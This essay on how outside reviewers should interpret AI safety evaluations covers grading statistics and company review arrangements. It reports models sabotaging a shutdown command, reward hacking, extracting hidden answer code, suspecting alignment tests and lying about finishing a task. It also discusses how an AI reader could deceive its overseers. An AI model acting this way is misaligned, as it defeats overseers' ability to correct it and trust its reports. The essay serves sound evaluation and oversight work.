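Google DeepMind researchers re-examined one of the alarming results. Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, had reported that models working on maths problems sometimes sabotaged a command to shut down. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the DeepMind researchers read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced in Palisade's test and concluded that the model was trying to complete what it treated as its main task. When they stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model stopped resisting.

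The changed prompt is better evidence than the written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused the behaviour. But Google also made the model, so these interpreters were independent of the test's designers but not of the company with a stake in the result. A model that blocks a shutdown command to finish its maths problems could still cause serious trouble, whatever the reason.

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) measured how much researchers' choices can affect findings about emergent misalignment, in which a model retrained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave more generally. When they scored the same answers with different AI judges and different treatments of borderline scores, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also retrained a small model on harmless examples of unpopular artistic tastes, and 5.88% of its coherent answers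 still counted as misaligned. Without that comparison, a researcher who found a similar rate after training on harmful examples might wrongly blame the harmful content.

Critics of *Lessons from a Chimp* accept some of its points but reply that one example is enough to disprove a claim that a model always follows its rules, even without a control condition. That is correct, but one example doesn't show how often the model breaks its rules. The critics also defend words such as "deceive", because it is hard to define deception without mentioning what the deceiver believes. Gupta and colleagues would keep such words if each study defines them by observable behaviour. For claims about why a model misbehaves, they want experiments that change the suspected cause and test other explanations. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that some experiments lacked hypotheses but maintains that the research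 points to concerning behaviour.

A more awkward defence is that frightening demonstrations bring money and talent into AI safety even when they exaggerate. Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, thinks the added resources probably do outweigh the distortion in how they are used, but also expects such demonstrations to damage the field's credibility, direct money to particular threats and make progress harder to measure. This defence supports outside interpretation, because a designer who believes that exaggeration does good has a motive to exaggerate that a statement of financial interests would not reveal.

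One weakness of *Lessons from a Chimp* is that it relies on selected examples and doesn't count how many scheming studies make each mistake. It also criticizes only experiments published by mid-2025, so we can't use it to determine whether newer models scheme.

### Whether preregistration and blinding are enough

A team may not be able to deal with its own bias just by registering a plan and blinding its graders. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examines tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful answers from a model. Kaur recommends preregistration because it prevents a company from reframing its results later, but says that independent evaluation is needed for the "conflict of interest that no methodological reform resolves". Kaur gives no argument for this, though the paper's mathematics suggests why it may be true.

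Suppose a company sends a model *n* separate requests and gets no harmful answers. Let *p*₁ be the rate of harmful answers from an unacceptable model and *p*₀ the rate from an acceptable one. The clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by

((1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀))^*n*

With 520 requests and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the likelihood ratio for a clean result is 0.07, so the odds of the higher rate against the lower fall to about a fourteenth of what they were. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and a clean result is hardly any evidence against the higher rate. A company can do this calculation before the run, which leaves it less room to overstate the result afterwards.

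But someone has to decide how far the odds must fall. Under Kaur's rule, this depends on the starting odds and on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a release unnecessarily. Suppose the odds start even and the rates are 1% and 0.5%. If an unsafe release is ten times worse than an unnecessary delay, the odds must fall to a tenth, which takes 458 requests. If it is a hundred times worse, they must fall to a hundredth, which takes 915.

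A clean result on 520 requests would justify releasing the model under the lower assumed figure but not under the higher one. The company has a reason to prefer the lower figure, because it pays for a delay while other people may suffer much of the harm from an unsafe model. Registering that figure would show readers that the company didn't change it later, but the company would still have chosen it.

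The company also decides what counts as a separate trial. If an expert sends a hundred requests and adapts each one to the previous reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. Kaur considers inflating this count the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their favour. An evaluator could register the wrong count in advance and then follow the plan exactly.

Blinding can't make designers forget why they wrote an item. The table compares how well each measure deals with the causes of misreading described above.

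| Cause of misreading | Registered plan | Blinding | Outside interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting a result | Fixes the grading rules, but graders still have to apply them | Helps a great deal | Helps if the outsider expects something else or nothing in particular |
| Having a stake | Exposes later changes, but leaves the original choices to the designer | Hides which late decisions would help | Helps if the outsider has no stake |
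| Knowing what an item was for | Does not help | Does not help the designer | Helps if the outsider reads the items before learning their purpose |
| Stopping the search for errors | Can require the same checks whatever the score | Makes the team finish its checks before seeing the score | Gives someone else a reason to start looking again |

A public plan and blinded grading may be enough when a company makes a narrow claim, such as only that its model answered 246 of 300 items correctly. An outside interpreter has little to add if anyone can inspect the plan and the answers. But if the company says that the model matches a trained technician, readers need someone outside the company to judge whether the test supports that claim.

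### When interpreters share a theory

An interpreter who has no stake and took no part in the design can still repeat the designer's mistake if they share the designer's theory. Suppose a model does badly on a test of dangerous biology. A reader who assumes that the score reflects the model's best performance will conclude that it lacks the knowledge, while one who thinks that models can recognise tests and underperform on them will conclude very little. The two may agree on every number, and rereading the answers is unlikely to settle their dispute. They need a different experiment, such as retraining the model to bring out any knowledge that the test missed.

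Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?* describes how two schools of animal research both overlooked complex cognition in animals. Behaviourists studied simple actions under controlled conditions, such as pressing a lever for food. Naturalists saw sophisticated behaviour in the wild but tended to attribute it to instinct. Neither school tried to explain behaviour through beliefs or intentions, and later researchers were surprised by the cognitive abilities of crows, parrots and octopuses. A behaviourist who checked a naturalist's conclusions would have been independent in the usual sense, but would probably have overlooked those abilities too.

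A group of sceptics can share an assumption as easily as a group of enthusiasts, which complicates the lesson from the ape-language studies. Summerfield and colleagues favour parsimony, the principle that researchers should not credit an animal or a model with complex thought when a simpler explanation will do. Parsimony would have helped the people who worked with Washoe, but excessive caution led other researchers to underestimate animals for decades.

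In the protocol test, the shared theory might be that a model that finds planted errors in published protocols will also find the mistakes people make in the lab. A statistician from another institution might never question this, but a technician might, and so might a researcher who expects the model to fail. Summerfield and colleagues mention adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree work on a study together. If the designer and a critic agree before the run on what result would prove each of them wrong, they will have to state the assumptions that an interpreter who thinks like the designer would take for granted.

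## How a second reader works through the results

An independent interpreter who starts with the designer's summary can easily end up checking its claims instead of interpreting the results. After reading that a model "matches a trained technician", they will look for signs that it does or doesn't. The interpreter can prevent much of this by examining the evidence and writing down a conclusion before reading the designer's.

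### What the interpreter receives

In the invented protocol test, the designer should give the interpreter all 300 transcripts, which are full records of the model's attempts, including any reasoning it wrote. The designer also hands over the scoring program, the preregistration and the run settings (the exact model version, prompt, tools and reply length limit), but holds back the summary, charts and draft announcement.

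The interpreter should read a first batch of transcripts before opening the preregistration, because it reveals what the designer hoped to show. Reading the transcripts first gives the interpreter a better chance of noticing flaws such as the full stops missing from the altered steps.

The interpreter should also check that no runs have been left out of the results. Few evaluations run without problems the first time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs of each task, about 1,000 runs in all, with frequent restarts because software breaks or tasks need fixing. A team that restarts for good reasons may also be quicker to find a reason to restart when early scores are disappointing. In the protocol test, the interpreter could check the model provider's bill to see whether the team had collected 300 replies or 900.

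### Reading the transcripts

The interpreter could read all 54 failures and a random 100 of the 246 successes. The interpreter may also read a few transcripts that affect the result most, such as successes on the hardest items, but should exclude these from estimates of how common a problem is, because they were not chosen at random.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists hazards to look for. Reward hacking and contamination (the model has already seen the answers or can look them up) can raise a score. Refusals, faulty items and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) can lower it. Some of these are visible only in the transcript. For example, the model may have used the missing full stop to pick the right step. A reply may also be marked wrong because it was cut off by the length limit.

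METR looks for both kinds of error. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible reward hacking, and then several people review the flagged runs and settle any changes to the scores. It also checks whether the model being tested had enough tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. This routine is practical for 1,000 long runs, but reviewers would also need to check a random sample of the unflagged cases to estimate how many the search missed, as with OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro.

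A token limit also restricts what a reader can conclude from a score. OpenAI cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so the score was only a lower bound on what the model could do.

### Regrading and measuring agreement

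Next, two readers judge the 100 sampled successes separately, without knowing which model wrote them. They call a success genuine if the model identified the laboratory error and not just a trace left by the script that planted it. Suppose they reach these verdicts:

| | Second reader: genuine | Second reader: not genuine |
|---|---|---|
| First reader: genuine | 60 | 10 |
| First reader: not genuine | 10 | 20 |

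They agree on 80 of the 100 cases. But each reader calls 70 successes genuine, and two people who handed out verdicts at random at that rate would also agree quite often. Both would say "genuine" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and "not genuine" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, for a total of 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the readers got beyond that:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

So the readers achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance. In 1977, Richard Landis and Gary Koch labeled kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", though they admitted the divisions were arbitrary. With only 100 cases, the 95% interval for this kappa runs from roughly 0.34 to 0.71.

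Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If the readers had agreed on 78 genuine successes and 2 false ones, and disagreed on the other 20 with each calling 10 of them genuine, they would still have agreed on 80%, but kappa would be only 0.05. The interpreter should therefore publish the whole table. Publishing only each reader's total would be even more misleading, because both readers counted 70 genuine successes in the first case and would seem to agree perfectly.

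At a kappa of 0.52, the interpreter should first check whether the disagreement affects the conclusion. Between 60 and 80 of the 100 sampled successes are genuine, depending on who is right about the disputed cases. At those rates, between 148 and 197 of all 246 successes are right answers. Even if the sample contained unusually few genuine successes, the total would probably be no higher than about 213. Under the team's plan, a total of 226 or fewer shows that accuracy is below 80%, so the model fails whichever reader is right.

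If the threshold had been 60%, or 180 right answers, the dispute would matter. The readers would go back to the 20 disputed transcripts and write down their reasons. Some disagreements would turn out to be oversights, and others would come from a rule that is vague about, for example, a reply that mentions both the missing full stop and the wrong temperature. The readers should tighten the rule and try it on fresh transcripts, because agreement on cases they have just discussed is weak evidence that the rule is clear. A third reader can decide the remaining cases, but the report should still give the range. If agreement stays this low on the fresh sample, "genuine success" may be too vague to support a single number.

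### Rerunning the analysis

Running the designer's code on the raw outputs shows whether the published numbers came from that code, but not whether the code is right. To check that, the interpreter has to write the main analysis again from the preregistration, which is usually quick for a single accuracy figure and slower for a statistical model. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in a technical setting that had affected its published measurements. Rerunning the old code would have produced the same wrong numbers.

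The interpreter should also change any doubtful choice, such as how to count unreadable replies, and check whether the conclusion still holds. Readers need to know if the conclusion depends on one such choice, even when the designer registered that choice in advance.

### Writing the conclusion, then comparing

The interpreter now writes down the strongest claim the results support, any tempting claims they don't support, and the evidence that would change either judgement. For the protocol test, the strongest claim might be "the model often picks out the altered step in published protocols, but in many cases it may be using a flaw in the test". The interpreter dates and saves this text, and only then opens the designer's summary and lists the differences.

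The interpreter may well change their mind at this stage, since the designer may have noticed something important, but they should keep the first version. METR (2026) followed a similar order when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Someone who has only the final text cannot tell what the editing changed.

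The second reader should compare the two accounts claim by claim, because they may agree on one point and differ on another. For example, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold.

### When to consult the designer

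The designer knows which runs crashed, what each column in the data means and whether a tool stopped working halfway through. The interpreter can ask the designer about these facts at any time, preferably in writing so that others can see the answers.

Often the most useful question a second reader can ask is how the data were chosen. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI that began with about 285 transcripts. OpenAI later explained that its staff had found these by searching for particular signs of the behaviour in question. After the investigators asked how the datasets had been built and pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search, including some from the first set. The investigators then substantially revised and expanded their report. They could not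 have corrected for the narrow selection by reading the first set more carefully.

The interpreter should write a conclusion before asking the designer what the results mean. If the interpreter asks the designer "should this reply count as right?", the answer will reflect the designer's hopes and theories as well as the facts. When a grading rule is too unclear to apply, the interpreter can ask about an invented reply, so that the designer cannot tell which way the answer will move the score. Once the conclusion is on record, the designer should read it and point out errors, and the interpreter should decide what to change.

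### When cheating counts as success

METR's time-horizon tests show how much a close reading can change a result. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

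According to OpenAI's playbook, GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, which the automated scores alone could not have revealed. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. The first estimate would suggest that the model can often complete tasks that take an expert well over a working day, while the second would suggest that it usually fails at them.

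Deciding what to do with the cheating can be harder than finding it. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
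|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The usual rule, which counts cheating attempts as failures, may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Excluding those attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative ones for a strong model. Counting them as successes measures how well the model gets credit, whether or not it cheats. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often models cheat, so an interpreter should check whether the instructions clearly ruled out the shortcut.

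METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI abilities, that the model was not far ahead of others in software and research tasks. That judgement is reasonable, but it rests mainly on evidence from outside METR's own test, some of it from the company that made the model. METR was right to say so, because a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" and the conclusion would assume that the conclusion was based on that figure.

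### When the model suspects a test

A transcript can also make a reassuring result less convincing without changing the score. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly, because a high score might lead to the removal of some of its abilities or block its release. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that GPT-5.5 still got 99.6% of the answers right on a test where the incentive was to score below 50%, and 100% on two other sets of questions.

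However, in 52% of the samples where the model had that incentive, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). In some samples, the model named the type of test. Without the incentive, the figure was 0%. The model may therefore have answered honestly because it had guessed what the test was for. Apollo could find these signs only because OpenAI gave it access to the model's reasoning.

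If both published percentages refer to the same answers, wrong answers made up only 0.4% of the total. Even if all of them fell in the 48% of samples without clear signs of suspicion, the model got at least 99.2% of those samples right. So it also did well when it voiced little or no suspicion. The model may still have suspected a test without writing that down. Rereading can't rule this out, so Apollo would need a more convincing scenario or a method that doesn't rely on what the model writes.

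Short summaries often leave out such complications. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its assessments, reports only the overall conclusion that Apollo found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming in GPT-5.5 than in the comparison models. That is consistent with the detailed results, but the list omits the 52% and the finding that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

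A drop in how often a model says it suspects a test is also ambiguous. Forkast, a news site, quotes Apollo's warning about GPT-5.6 that a lower rate could mean either that the model suspects tests less often or that evaluators can see its suspicion less easily. Forkast concludes that the model has learned not to voice its awareness, because it reasons more often than its predecessor did about how it will be graded. That conclusion doesn't follow, because this reasoning was visible and a model can think about its grade without suspecting that its alignment is being tested.

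METR faced a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The model misbehaved fairly openly, which reassured METR that OpenAI would also detect something worse, and METR wrote that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less. Both views are defensible, but together they make it hard to say which results would be reassuring. An interpreter who reasons this way should state before the next test what evidence would show that a model had really improved.

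Combining results from different tests can also create a pattern that doesn't exist within any of them. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* explains that Apollo Research first reported a link between GPT-5's awareness of tests and its honesty, then withdrew that interpretation after looking within individual test environments. In an invented example of how such a link can arise, a model deceives in 5% of samples in one environment and 25% in another, whether or not it suspects a test. Each environment has 100 samples, and the model is suspicious in 80 of the first and 20 of the second. Across both environments, it deceives in 9% of the suspicious samples and 21% of the others. Suspicion seems to make the model more honest, although it has no effect in either environment. An interpreter should look at each environment separately before explaining an overall pattern.

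### When right answers support the wrong claim

Even when the transcripts contain no errors, a second reader sometimes needs to know the subject to interpret the results. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no published solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and Weil deleted his post.

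GPT-5 had found existing solutions to old problems in the literature, which was useful because such solutions can be hard to find when they appear in obscure papers or use different terms. But the announcement gave the impression that the model had done new mathematics. A statistician could have regraded every answer without discovering this problem, because the answers themselves were correct, but Bloom could discover it just by asking where the proofs came from.

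AI has since solved Erdős problems that really were open. In January 2026, for example, GPT-5.2 and Harmonic's Aristotle system produced a computer-checked proof for problem 728, and AI later proved much more famous conjectures. Computer checking removes most doubt about whether a proof is correct, but someone who knows the field still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and that nobody had answered it before.

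### AI models as readers

One person can read 300 short replies in a few days, but the records of AI agents that work for hours take much longer to read. METR's investigators at OpenAI had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If each contained one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years to read them all. The three investigators had six days, so agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, although the same model had produced some of the transcripts.

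METR believes the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI agents. But it found that the agents had worse judgement than human researchers. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, but often failed to highlight the most important findings. Spot checks were difficult because short extracts made little sense without the surrounding text, so the investigators had to accept much of the analysis without verifying it.

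Critics objected to using a model that was itself under study, and METR's report partly supports their objection. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may have been too charitable. METR noticed no case of deliberate deception by its AI readers, but was not confident it would have detected one.

These two problems need different remedies. A person can find out whether an AI reader is too charitable by reading a random sample of transcripts and comparing verdicts. A deceptive reader would be harder to catch, because it could judge routine cases accurately and hide the few that matter. The critics are right that the method is least reliable when the models are working together against their developers, which is also when an investigation is most important.

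Using a model from another developer would reduce the conflict, though a company may refuse to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. That model could also share some of the same tendencies. The investigators can use two different models and read the cases where they disagree. They can also require an exact quotation for every verdict, so that a person can find the passage and read it in context.

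Another precaution is to mix in transcripts where people already know the answer. If an AI reader catches 27 of 30 planted cases of cheating, its detection rate for cases of that kind is probably between 74% and 97%. As with planted errors in protocols, the rate for real cases may be lower. The set should also include honest transcripts, because a reader that flags every transcript as cheating would catch all 30 planted cases.

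## Choosing how independent the reviewer must be

A second reader can follow all these steps and still achieve little if the company withholds transcripts or refuses to let anyone publish the conclusion. Whether the company can do this depends on who employs the reader, who pays them and what they have signed. A reviewer may be free of the company in one respect and tied to it in another, so an outsider learns very little from the word "independent" alone.

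### Independent in what way, and of whom

IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for checking software, divides reviewers' independence into technical, managerial and financial independence, and NASA uses the same division for its own software. Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in building the system and work out for themselves what it should do. Managerial independence means that they choose what to examine and can report problems without the developers' approval. Financial independence means that the developers don't control the reviewers' budget, so they can't end an unwelcome review by cutting its funding.

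Suppose the team behind the invented protocol test hires a retired technician to read the model's answers. The technician is technically independent because they had no part in the design. But if the team picks which 100 answers to send, and can hire someone else next time, the technician has little managerial or financial independence. The team could instead ask the company's audit department, which has its own budget and reports to the board. The auditors would be independent of the team in all three ways, but they would still work for the company that wants to sell the model.

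Independence is also not enough to make a review useful. In 2011 US bank regulators issued guidance on the statistical models that banks use to price loans and estimate risks. The regulators called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective, informed people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. They wrote that this takes incentives, competence and influence, and that a bank should judge its reviewers' independence by what they do and achieve, whatever their place in the organisation. An outside professor whose report nobody has to answer may provide less effective challenge than a stubborn colleague whose objections can delay a launch. The comparison with banks is limited, because a regulator can penalise a bank that ignores its own reviewers, while most reviews of AI evaluations are voluntary.

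The table compares five common choices, from the nearest to the company to the furthest from it.

| Reviewer | What they can usually see | Who can overrule them | Who pays them | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Almost everything, including informal discussions | Their manager, who may also manage the designer | The company | The company |
| Separate internal team | The same, if senior managers insist on it | Senior executives | The company, from another budget | The company |
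| Paid contractor | Whatever the contract grants | The company can ignore the advice or hire someone else | The company | Often the company, through a right of approval |
| Unpaid outside group | Whatever the company agrees to share | The company can ignore the advice or withdraw access | Donors, though the company may provide free use of its models | Depends on the agreement |
| Government institute | Whatever companies share, or the law lets it demand | Ministers can redirect it, and companies can ignore it if it has no legal powers | Taxpayers | The government, within its confidentiality agreements |

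Reviewers who are more independent of the company often have less access to information. A colleague may know that the team ran the test three times, while a government institute may see only the final run. Independent reviewers can also face pressures from outside the company, such as changes in government policy. In 2025 the British and American governments both renamed their AI safety institutes and changed the institutes' priorities.

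### Reviewers inside the company

Google DeepMind has a group outside the model development team run "assurance evaluations" at important stages to inform release decisions, according to Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 (2024). The group keeps its test questions secret from the developers and tells them only the general findings, so they can't train the model on the questions. This gives the group a good deal of technical independence, but it doesn't remove the whole company's interest in a successful product.

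OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the gpt-oss tests, is closer to an internal interpreter. Under the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group examines the evidence on severe risks and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the decision, which the board can reverse. The group can therefore influence the decision but not veto it, and its members depend on the company for their jobs.

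An internal review becomes more credible if the company publishes it, because outsiders can then see what the reviewers objected to. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* together with one review by two named colleagues and another by METR, so readers could compare the two reviews. Publishing an internal review takes little effort and gives the reviewers a reason to be thorough, since their reputations are at stake.

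Anthropic also relies on the rest of its staff for scrutiny. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires that at least 200 employees receive the complete text of each Risk Report, the company's regular account of the catastrophic risks from its models. The policy also lets staff report breaches anonymously and bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. With this many readers, someone is more likely to notice if the public version leaves out something important. But employees may hold shares in the company, and being allowed to raise concerns doesn't oblige them to check the evidence.

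The least independent reviewer may be the model being assessed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review by Claude of the report's misalignment assessment, which covers Claude models. Claude can read a long document quickly and may find real mistakes. But its approval is weak evidence that the assessment is right, because a model with undesirable goals might have a motive to approve it, and a well-behaved model could share its developers' assumptions.

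### OpenAI's three forms of outside assessment

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways the company uses outsiders, which differ in how much of the evaluation the outsiders control.

In an independent evaluation, an outside team designs the tests, runs them and interprets the results. This is the most independence an evaluation can have while the company controls access to the model. For GPT-5, such teams tested areas including cyberattacks, deception and the planning of laboratory work. OpenAI gave them early versions of the model, some with fewer safeguards, and let some teams read the model's reasoning.

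In a methodology review, outsiders assess the company's methods and evidence without rerunning the tests. OpenAI chose this for its gpt-oss models because retraining a large model to mimic misuse takes equipment and skills that few organisations outside the big AI companies have. Over several weeks, the reviewers read the model's outputs and details of the retraining, then made recommendations. OpenAI published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. Reviewers can spot a flawed method or an exaggerated conclusion this way, but they are less likely to notice a missing result because the company supplies the evidence.

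In expert probing, specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and fill in a survey. Biologists invented scenarios for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and tried them on versions that answer every request, however harmful. They then rated how much the model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. Their experience helps them judge whether the advice would work, but they are less reliable judges of what a beginner could do with it, because people who know a subject well tend to forget what beginners find hard. OpenAI combined the ratings with its other evidence and made the final interpretation itself.

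A company can describe any of these as "external testing", so a reader can't tell from the phrase whether outsiders reached their own conclusion or filled in a form that the company then interpreted.

### The right to approve publications

OpenAI's post includes extracts from its contracts with outside assessors. The assessors must submit any publication to OpenAI for review and written approval. OpenAI gives confidentiality and factual accuracy as its reasons, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that were published after such a review.

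Those examples show that the company approves some detailed reports, but not how often it refuses, because readers never see the reports it blocks. Checking facts also doesn't require a right of approval. The assessor could send the company a draft, consider its corrections and make the final decision, as a newspaper does with the subject of an article.

The contract also defines confidential information to include the outputs of any model version that the public can't use at the time of publication. An assessor can wait for a model's release and then seek approval to publish results from the public version. But the company may never release early versions or versions without safeguards, so results from those would stay confidential even after the product is on sale. These may be the most informative results about what the model can do, and no outsider can reproduce them. The contract's terms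 are also confidential, so readers would know little about these restrictions if OpenAI had not published the extracts.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised outside evaluators more freedom. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the discussions as saying that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices could carry trade secrets to competitors.

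This worry is reasonable, because someone who has seen how one company trains its models could save a rival months of work. But another of Reuters' sources pointed out that evaluators may need the same facts to judge the risk. For example, the amount of computing power used for training is commercially sensitive, but it also helps them estimate how quickly the next model will improve.

One proposal under discussion was for company employees to watch the evaluators at work. This could reduce leaks, but staff may be less willing to talk about problems in front of a colleague. Another was to bar evaluators placed in one company from working at a competitor at the same time, which would make comparisons between companies harder. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI within a single month, including the models'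 unedited reasoning.

### Who may review Anthropic's risk reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 8, 2026, sets unusually specific criteria for outside reviewers. They must have significant experience with evaluations of dangerous abilities and know how such evaluations can mislead. They must also have reasons to be candid, so a team whose income and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies is unsuitable. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, must approve the choice of reviewer.

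These rules exclude the most obvious conflicts, but an organisation that gets 90% of its income from AI companies doesn't depend on them "entirely", and the policy doesn't specify whether a large contract counts as a financial interest.

Outside review is mandatory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably contributed to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. This is a very high bar. The ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon would not be enough to meet it, although the policy treats this as a catastrophic risk. Anthropic also decides whether a model meets the bar. The trust can request a review of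 any report, which partly makes up for this.

Outside reviewers' comments will usually arrive too late to affect the decision under review, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve the report before it goes to the board. Anthropic commits to giving reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it. It intends to work toward having outside reviews finished before the board completes its own, and says it may require this later. Until then, a critical review can embarrass the company or influence its next decision, but will seldom delay the current one.

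Reviewers assess the strength of the reasoning, note any disagreement with the main claims, and say whether the company hid too much from the public. The policy doesn't limit what they can publish, except that they must protect confidential information.

### How outsiders reviewed the August report

METR, an outside reviewer, assessed the August 2026 Risk Report's section on misalignment in October and its section on automated research in November. Under the policy, a full review also requires someone outside the company to see every other section, including the one on chemical and biological weapons, so METR's two reviews would not have been enough by themselves.

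The two reviews had different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. After hearing its comments, the reviewers changed some wording and improved one of their methods, but kept their conclusions. The veto is hard to reconcile with the policy's promise about publication, unless Anthropic regarded this as something less than a full review. Anyone who wants to know a reviewer's rights therefore needs to see the terms of that particular review, since a general policy may not describe them.

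For the November review, METR had far more non-public information. The terms let Anthropic remove confidential details, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material was important to METR's findings.

| Arrangement | Could the company block the whole review? | What could it remove? | What could the reviewer say about removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published contract extracts | Yes | Anything, by withholding approval | The contract's terms are confidential |
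| METR's October review for Anthropic | Yes, but it did not | Anything, but it removed nothing | METR stated that there were none |
| METR's November review for Anthropic | METR mentions only a right to remove material | Non-public information | That it happened, and whether it affected the findings |

Access to the private report mattered in practice. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version added that a factor of more than two was plausible. An outsider with only the public report could have checked its logic, but would not have learned how close the company thought it was to a factor of two.

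Even the private report is a selection of evidence made by the company. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomes the transparency of Risk Reports but points out that they rely largely on self-reporting. A reviewer can reduce this problem by asking for documents that the company did not offer. For its earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR used additional non-public material, some of which it had obtained during a previous review.

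### Working inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything about its safety work, because some details would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators who can see those details can publish a judgement based on them.

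Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions under this arrangement. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The evaluators use Anthropic's equipment and offices.

Evaluators in this position can watch a model during training and talk to the people who build it, so they can discover problems that nobody mentioned in a report. But they may come to like the staff, depend on their help and adopt their view of which risks are realistic. Banking regulators face the same danger when they place supervisors inside a bank. It could help to rotate the evaluators and to have a colleague who has never worked in the building read their draft.

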